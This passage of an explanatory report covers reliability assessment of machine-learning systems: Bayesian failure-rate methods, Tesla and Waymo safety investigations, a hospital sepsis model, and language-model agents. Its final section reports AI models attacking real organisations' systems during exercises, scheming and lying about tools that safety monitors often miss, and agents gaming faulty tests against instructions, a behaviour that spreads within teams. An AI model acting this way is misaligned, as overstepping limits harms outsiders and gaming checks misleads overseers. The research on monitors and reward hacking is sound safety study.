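$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

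The three numbers add up to 1. The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, unless engineers choose a prior other than one half. A situation with no data has an uncertainty of 1 and an expected success rate of 50%.

A car's sensors may not identify its situation with certainty, so CUBICS can split an observation between situations. If the sensor data indicate an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the tally for rain and 0.2 to the tally for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the estimates for each situation into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

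Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then tested an object detector on labelled driving images from the public dataset BDD100K, not on records from a working fleet. The table gives the results for people in the images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
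|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

An engineer who saw only the pooled 65.3% and its tiny uncertainty would not see the severe weakness in fog, and so would have no reason to collect more images of foggy mornings. Combining the estimates for the separate situations gave the same 65.3% but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined estimate also allows for how little data some situations have and for doubt about how often each one occurs.

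The two averages agree because the share of each situation was taken from the same images. Tallying each situation separately gives a better average only when those shares change. For example, if half of the people appeared on clear days and half on rainy nights, the detector would find about 62% of them, but the pooled figure would still be 65.3%.

The uncertainty score can look small even when the success rate could lie in a wide range. For fog at dawn or dusk the score is 0.083, but the 22 observations are compatible with a success rate from about 10% to 44%. Even 44% is well below the pooled rate, so the weakness is probably real, unless most of the 22 people came from a few similar images. Herd and colleagues cite this situation as an example of apparently adequate performance that needs more testing, but a success rate of 25% is not adequate.

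The prior matters most where data are scarcest. One truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The observed success rate was therefore 0%, but CUBICS gave an expected rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. This estimate avoids a firm conclusion from one truck, but most of it comes from the prior. With no data, the whole estimate would come from the prior, so the overall average would include an assumed success rate for the bus in the tunnel, and only the uncertainty would show this.

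Errors in recognising the situation can do more damage. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other tallies and found that even small amounts visibly improved the estimate for fog. Their formulas imply that if the system mistook just 1% of the clear-day observations for fog at dawn or dusk, the expected success rate there would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. This suggests that such errors can make the assessment overconfident, although Herd and colleagues concluded that they do not.

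### Taking the least favourable prior

CUBICS uses a fixed prior, which can be too optimistic. Bayesian assessors generally face this problem. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates with the operating record. The available evidence rarely justifies a complete distribution. An assessor may be able to defend "90% confident that the developers met their target" but not the distribution's exact shape, and the shape can affect the result.

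Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, does not require the assessor to choose a shape for the prior distribution. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements gives after the update.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic version. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than a development target $\varepsilon$, and needs to show that it is no higher than a looser limit $b$. After $n$ trials without failure, the least favourable prior has only two points. It places the good components exactly at $\varepsilon$, where a clean record is least likely for them, and the bad ones just above $b$, where it is most likely for them. The remaining confidence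 is

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the target is one failure in 10,000 trials and the limit is one in 1,000. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs 830 failure-free trials to reach 95% confidence in the limit. An assessor who starts with 50% needs about 3,270. The rule of three, which uses no prior evidence, requires 3,000. A strong case for the development process can therefore replace much of the testing, but a weak one does not reduce it under this method.

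### Recovering from a single failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when such a component eventually fails. Its example is a monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

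Even compiling the record takes judgement. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, engineers can usually tell from what happens next whether that was the right decision. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so they have to work out from the logs what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct.

Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total failure rate is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per classification. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a vehicle safety target. The monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ classifications without a failure, which gives 95% confidence in some limit $b$. Then it fails once. The number of further failure-free classifications needed to return to 95% confidence in the same limit depends on how the assessor models the failure:

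| Model | Further failure-free classifications needed |
|---|---|
| Counts failures without distinguishing the types | About $10^{10}$ |
| Distinguishes the types, and assumes that each has a rate of at least $10^{-15}$ | About $10^{13}$ |
| Distinguishes the types, but sets a minimum only for the total rate | No number is enough |

At ten classifications per second each, 1,000 cars driving nonstop would take almost three years to build up the original record and more than 30 years to add another $10^{13}$ classifications.

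The models differ in how strongly the failure indicates that the monitor is bad. If the assessor only counts failures, the least favourable prior includes a good monitor with a failure rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ and a bad one whose rate is less than 1% higher. Either could easily have produced the failure, so it hardly changes the confidence. If the types are separate, the prior can assign a good monitor a rate of only $10^{-15}$ for this type of error. The failure is then about 100,000 times as likely to come from a bad monitor. Without a minimum rate for each type, the prior can assign a good monitor a rate of zero for this type of error, so a single one proves that the monitor is bad.

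Salako and Muhammad conclude that a method designed to be conservative can give optimistic results if the data leave out details such as the type of failure. All their models agree when no failures have occurred. When failures have occurred but nobody recorded their types, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

The figure of $10^{13}$ makes the setback look worse than it is. The assessor is trying to restore a limit less than 1% above the development target, and distinguishing between two such similar rates takes very many trials. By the same formula, the assessor can still have 95% confidence immediately after the failure, with no new data, that the failure rate is below about $1.23 \times 10^{-10}$, only 12% higher than the limit before the failure. This result depends on the assumed minimum of $10^{-15}$ for each type, without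 which the worst-case confidence is zero for every limit.

### Why a long clean record can lower confidence

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but ten classifications per second from one car are clearly not independent. Failures can cluster because a difficult condition such as low sun lasts for many inputs in a row. Salako and Zhao also point out that a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely, and that operating conditions can get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

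If failures cluster, so do successes. Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters: the overall failure rate $x$, and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed immediately by another. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

Trials are independent when $\lambda$, the probability that one failure is followed by another, equals the failure rate $x$. If a component fails on 1% of independent trials, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is about one in 23,000. If the failure rate is still 1% but $\lambda$ is 99%, failures come in runs of about 100 with long gaps in between, and the chance of 1,000 successes rises to 89%. The rule of three would then usually put the failure rate below 0.3% when it is really 1%.

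An assessor may think it very likely, but not certain, that tests are statistically independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, built that doubt into conservative Bayesian inference and applied the method to a nuclear power plant's protection system. They found that assuming independence could make an assessment extremely optimistic.

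If there is even a slight doubt that trials are independent, additional successes can eventually reduce the worst-case confidence. A simplified prior shows why. As before, the target is one failure in 10,000 and the limit is one in 1,000. The assessor is 90% confident that the component meets its target. Nearly all of the remaining 10% is the probability that the component fails slightly more than once in 1,000 independent trials. The last 0.1% is the probability that it has the same failure rate but operates in conditions that never change during the record, so it either fails every time or, far more probably, never fails.

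| Trials without failure | Confidence if only a bad component can have unchanging conditions | Confidence if good and bad components are equally likely to have them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 830 | 95% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 50,000 | 86% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 90% |

At first, the clean record rules out the bad component with independent trials, and confidence rises. But even the good component should fail about ten times in 100,000 independent trials, and the chance that it never fails is one in 22,000. A component in unchanging benign conditions would almost certainly produce the same record, however high its failure rate elsewhere. A long enough record without failures is therefore better explained by such conditions than by a reliable component with independent trials.

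The last column shows how much of this collapse comes from a pessimistic assumption. If unchanging conditions are just as likely for a good component as for a bad one, confidence returns to the original 90% after a very long clean record, so the record makes no difference. The worst-case method allows the more pessimistic combination because nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. An assessor who can argue that weather and traffic persist equally for all components should include that argument in the stated evidence.

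Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern in a more detailed model with two types of failure. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rose with the number of successes, then fell towards zero. The smaller the doubt, the longer the results stayed close to those of the model that assumes independence. An assessor can therefore calculate how long a clean record remains useful.

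In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a record with a few failures gave more confidence than one with none, because isolated failures, each followed by a return to success, are evidence that conditions are changing and that the trials are not all repeating one easy case. Developers can get similar evidence without waiting for failures by spreading the trials over different routes, seasons and times of day. Separate tallies like those in CUBICS help show whether the trials were varied in this way, but only for conditions that somebody has listed.

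### Carrying a record over to new software

An operating record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that the guidance in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows statistics from past use only if the software has not changed at all. Retraining changes the whole network. If Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars received a new model every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If no one died in that distance, the rule of three would put the upper bound on that version's fatality rate at about 150 times the human rate.

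A change in the surroundings causes a similar problem. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between major software updates or changes in the driving environment. They point to extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that apply evidence from before a change to the period after it, provided the assessor can justify some confidence that the component is no less reliable afterwards.

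That confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network, because retraining can fix some errors and introduce others. Developers can run both versions on the same recorded inputs and examine every case where their outputs differ. This works well for inputs like those in the recordings. But if the bus has never been through a tunnel, the comparison gives no more evidence about how the new version would behave in one than there was for the old version.

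## Observation of deployed systems: vehicles and medicine

An operating record shows how many failures occurred, and investigating individual failures can show what caused them. Sometimes the cause is a condition that nobody had listed as a separate situation. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes files on suspected defects in vehicles and their software. Companies must also tell NHTSA why they are recalling a product. A software recall rarely involves a workshop visit, because the company can send an update or restrict where the cars may drive.

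### Glare, dust and late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

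NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. Drivers were using FSD in these conditions, so in practice the conditions were inside the operational design domain (ODD), whatever the designers had intended. Tesla has not published how much glare its training data contained, but a company with millions of cars on the road would be familiar with low sun. It seems more likely that the system mishandled a familiar condition than that it met a rare one missing from its data.

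Tesla started work on an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency moved the case to a more detailed stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, and added six incidents for analysis. It later asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers.

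Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in poor visibility, so the nine crashes cannot be converted into a crash rate for those conditions. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but would still combine miles driven in clear and poor visibility. If glare, fog and dust affect 2% of FSD's miles, the rate of these crashes per mile driven in poor visibility is 50 times their rate over all miles.

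The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks some may be missing. A crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, according to a letter released by Senator Markey's office, so the most severe crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the data.

Crash counts also depend on how close to impact the system must have been on. NHTSA asked for every poor-visibility crash in which FSD was on at any time in the last 15 seconds, while Senator Markey's office has questioned Tesla's use of a five-second window. A crash in which the driver took control eight seconds before impact could count under the first rule but not the second. Outsiders can check little of this. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes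 federal crash records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them.

### School buses and a change in the software

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after media reports that one had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (School Transportation News, *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*).

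Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

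In the notation used earlier, $f$ changed and $p(x,y)$ stayed the same, because school buses and the law had not changed. This was therefore not a distribution shift. The condition was familiar and inside the ODD, and older versions of the software had not shown the behaviour. Good results from before September were therefore poor evidence about the cars on the road in October.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. Topka (2025) told the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by late November. The counts need not conflict, since Waymo included only citations it attributed to this fault.

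Neither count gives the failure rate per encounter with a stopped school bus. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. If a car met a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, 12 failures would be about one in 670 encounters, compared with one in 67 if it met one every 20,000 miles.

The problem recurred after the fix when a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up children on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

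This outwardly resembled the failures of the previous autumn, but the immediate cause was different. The car stopped and asked for help, as designers usually want an uncertain system to do, and the remote worker gave it the wrong answer. A tally of passed buses would combine both kinds of failure, although a better prediction model would not address the remote worker's mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this error too.

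Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published their account in March 2026, and Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

### A flooded road and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. This one event led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

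Deep water on a fast road was inside the operational design domain (ODD) and presumably rare in the data. An out-of-distribution detector might not have helped, because the car had already noticed the hazard but responded wrongly. On the same day, Waymo began to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD but did not improve how the cars handled floods. When the company filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

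Freeway construction zones have been harder to resolve. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into them. Six happened in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area cases to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

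Road works are familiar to drivers and fall within the ODD of a car that drives on freeways, but the arrangement of signs and cones differs at every closure. It is unclear from Waymo's explanation how far the data were at fault. More varied examples could help if the cars failed to recognise the road works, but if they recognised them and entered to avoid something else, the driving software's priorities needed correcting.

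All 13 entries happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries amount to far fewer than 13 independent failures.

In June Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles to recognise construction zones better, give the zones higher priority and slow down when they detect that they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. In November three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, and one tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

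Two more recalls followed, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says Waymo has no final fix. The June update may have dealt only with closures like those in the spring, or the later failures may have had a different cause. In either case, more than four months of freeway driving after the update was not enough to show that the problem was solved.

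### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of recalls suggests. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers work for Waymo and used its mileage data, but they took the crash data from reports that the company must file with NHTSA.

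The human benchmark needs adjusting because taxis and private cars drive in different places. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), also at Waymo, divide a county into small areas, calculate the human crash rate in each, and weight those rates by how much Waymo drives there. This is the same weighted sum as for a component's overall failure rate, with human drivers as the component and Waymo's operational profile as the weights.

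Suppose human drivers in a county have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a driverless taxi fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown, the right benchmark is 4.4, the human rate for that mix of miles. A fleet with 2.8 injury crashes per million miles would match the county average, but it would have 36% fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same places.

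In the real data, adjusting for location raised the benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. Chen and colleagues could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, where the effect ranged from a 2% decrease to a 16% increase.

Another correction allows for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. US government estimates suggest that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, so including them raises the benchmark by nearly half. This correction cannot by itself explain a large difference between a fleet's crash rate and the benchmark. A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than the corrected benchmark would still have about 71% fewer than the uncorrected one.

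There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on these streets, but much weaker evidence that they would do so in a new city. Engineers can calculate a human benchmark for the new city from local crash records, but applying Waymo's past percentage reduction to it assumes that local conditions change the crash rates of people and software proportionally. Snow, unfamiliar road layouts or different school-bus routes could affect one more than the other.

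A pooled average would be slow to reveal that the cars do worse in a new city. If that city accounts for 2% of the miles and the cars are no safer than people there, an 80% reduction elsewhere becomes 78.4% overall. Even showing that the cars match the average US driver in the new city would take about 3.9 million miles there without a reported injury. Waymo, which operates in 15 US cities, begins with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads. These tests can reveal new conditions early, but they do not replace the miles needed to measure safety.

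The 56.7 million miles were also on surface streets, so they gave no direct evidence about freeway closures. The last of them were driven months before the software release that caused the school-bus failures, and the data combine many earlier releases. Even a current crash rate would have missed the school-bus fault, because Waymo found no collisions caused by it. Passing a school bus is dangerous because a child may step out, but a crash rate reflects that danger only when someone is hit.

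### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals have an advantage over car makers in measuring failures, because they keep a record for every patient, including those for whom a model raised no alarm. Researchers can therefore count missed cases as well as false alarms.

The best-known example is a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, fitted the model to data from three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated its performance over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

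The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

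Distribution shift may explain only part of the gap, because the definition of a correct answer changed along with the patients. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included clinicians' orders, so it could score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. This form of leakage may have inflated the original results.

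Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the model did no better than chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from information that reflected clinicians' own recognition of sepsis. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

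### Why a clinical model appears to get worse

Even in one hospital, a model's performance can change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that the Epic model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients may have been sicker, in which case many of the extra alerts were justified. Alternatively, the model, which was fitted before COVID-19 existed, may have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis. The number of alerts alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

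Subasri and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, looked for data shifts without waiting for patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death within two weeks. Their monitor detected changes linked to the type of hospital, the laboratory tests and where patients were admitted from. Updating the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm reduced its loss of performance during the pandemic.

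That study replayed old records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explain in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* how a useful model can appear to fail once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80.

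| | No one acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that appear correct | 40% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 80% | 67% |

The model and the patients are the same in both columns, but 40 fewer patients deteriorate in the second. A monitoring team that saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that the model had drifted.

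The team can get a baseline by running the model silently before staff see its alerts, but that baseline goes out of date as patients and treatments change. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a current comparison, though this is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. Retraining on the new records without accounting for the effect of treatment could harm patients, because the model would learn to assign low risk to patients like those its alerts had saved.

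## Language models and agents: when the operating conditions cannot be listed

A sepsis model changes its own future data only when staff act on its alerts, but an agent changes them directly. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form, receives the results as new inputs, and continues until it finishes a task. If $a_t$ is the action that agent $f$ takes after the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the probability of a whole run of inputs is

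$$p_f(x_1,\dots,x_T) = p(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

An agent's own actions affect the distribution of situations it faces. Suppose a coding agent deletes a settings file by mistake at its third step. It then spends the rest of the run in a broken project, a situation its testers may never have tested. Shadow mode would not reveal this problem, because the agent's actions would not take effect and the file would still exist. A new version of the agent also changes the distribution, even if the users and tasks stay the same.

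People and other agents choose many of the remaining inputs. A request that makes a language model misbehave can spread among people who want that result, whereas fog does not become more common because a detector handles it badly. When such a request spreads, $P(s)$ rises in situations where $r(s)$ is high, so an average of $r(s)$ over last month's requests may be far too low.

It is also hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar. A language model first learns from so much text that almost any input resembles something in it. Developers then shape its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples. A request can resemble data from the first stage of training but nothing from the second, so the term "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the comparison data.

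Engineers can still limit what an agent can do, even if they cannot list what it will encounter. For example, if they don't give the agent permission to delete files, it cannot delete any, regardless of what it reads.

### Two goals that agree in training

A distribution shift can expose a wrong goal as well as a lack of skill. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. This can happen when two goals lead to the same actions throughout training. If both goals give equal rewards in every state that training reaches, no test on the training distribution can show which one the agent learned.

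The best-known early demonstration of goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but developers can do this only if they have thought of the unintended goal.

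*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar pattern in four cases where Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The goals "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without attacking outsiders" require the same actions in a sealed simulation, and diverge only when the model can reach outsiders.

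A model that was only mistaken about its surroundings should have stopped once the evidence was clear. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. This is evidence of a problem with the goal, though it comes from variations on one transcript, and the model may still have thought a simulation was more likely. The test also does not show what caused the problem. One possibility is that training rewarded solving exercises whatever the consequences. In some of the original incidents, the models tried to stop the task.

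### Detecting misbehaviour that nobody trained for

Developers often add a safety classifier, a second model that reads each conversation and flags misbehaviour. It may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its training data did not include. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD. Commercial classifiers have already been trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, then tested whether these classifiers could recognise those seven.

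They also combined the classifiers with two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The other used the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the classifier's internal features. The combined score was

$$S = S_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{detector}}$$

with $\lambda$ as large as possible without reducing the share of familiar misbehaviour caught. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar, harmless conversations. The table shows the share of bad conversations caught with a model of 9 billion parameters.

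| Misbehaviour | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests written to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding its use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming: noticing a test and planning later harm | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% | 59.9% |
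| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Familiar misbehaviour | 90.8% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, which are higher because they include the familiar misbehaviour. The detectors helped most with the kinds of misbehaviour that the classifier already caught fairly often, and hardly helped with insecure code or deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool barely changes it.

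In the Qwen2.5 family of models, a small classifier with detectors narrowly beat one 20 times larger without them, scoring 36.7% against 36.0%. Most of the lead was in scheming, where the small classifier was already ahead without any detector (35.8% against 24.8%). In the other family, Gemma 2, the smallest model with both detectors scored 34.8%, while the largest without them, about 13 times its size, scored 40.4%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model. If so, better settings would widen that gap. The experiments support adding a detector, but not using one as a general substitute for a larger classifier.

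False alarms are a more serious limit. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the classifier with both detectors flagged 97.8%. With only the Mahalanobis detector added, it flagged 98.4%, which fell to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. This remedy needs few examples, but someone must first find the new kind of input and check that it is harmless.

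Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and the seven kinds are equally common. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier alone would raise about 320 false alarms for each case caught, and adding the detectors would reduce this to about 255. If 1% of the harmless conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the classifier and detectors together would raise about 500 false alarms for each case caught.

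Developers cannot assume that training a classifier on a wider variety of known failures will prepare it for an unknown one. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on the one left out. With the smallest Gemma model, the share of scheming caught rose from 14% to 70%, but the share of insecure code caught reached only 0.3%.

### Agents that see one another's work

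Agents increasingly work in teams, where each one's output becomes part of the others' inputs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. Correct code would fail that test, so an agent could not both solve the problem and pass all the tests, as it normally could. The agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass the faulty test and to report any task that was impossible.

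Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with an automatic label showing whether it had passed the tests. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as passing, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The comparison between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Without seeing any cheat, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, and one cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, which is still a large effect. But the small change in wording was enough to make the original single-agent result a poor guide to how agents would behave under the team instructions, even before they saw each other's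 work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, and 20% of agents then cheated. When the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after the warning. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

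Group size matters too. If each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of cheating without any example to follow, the chance of at least one cheat is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

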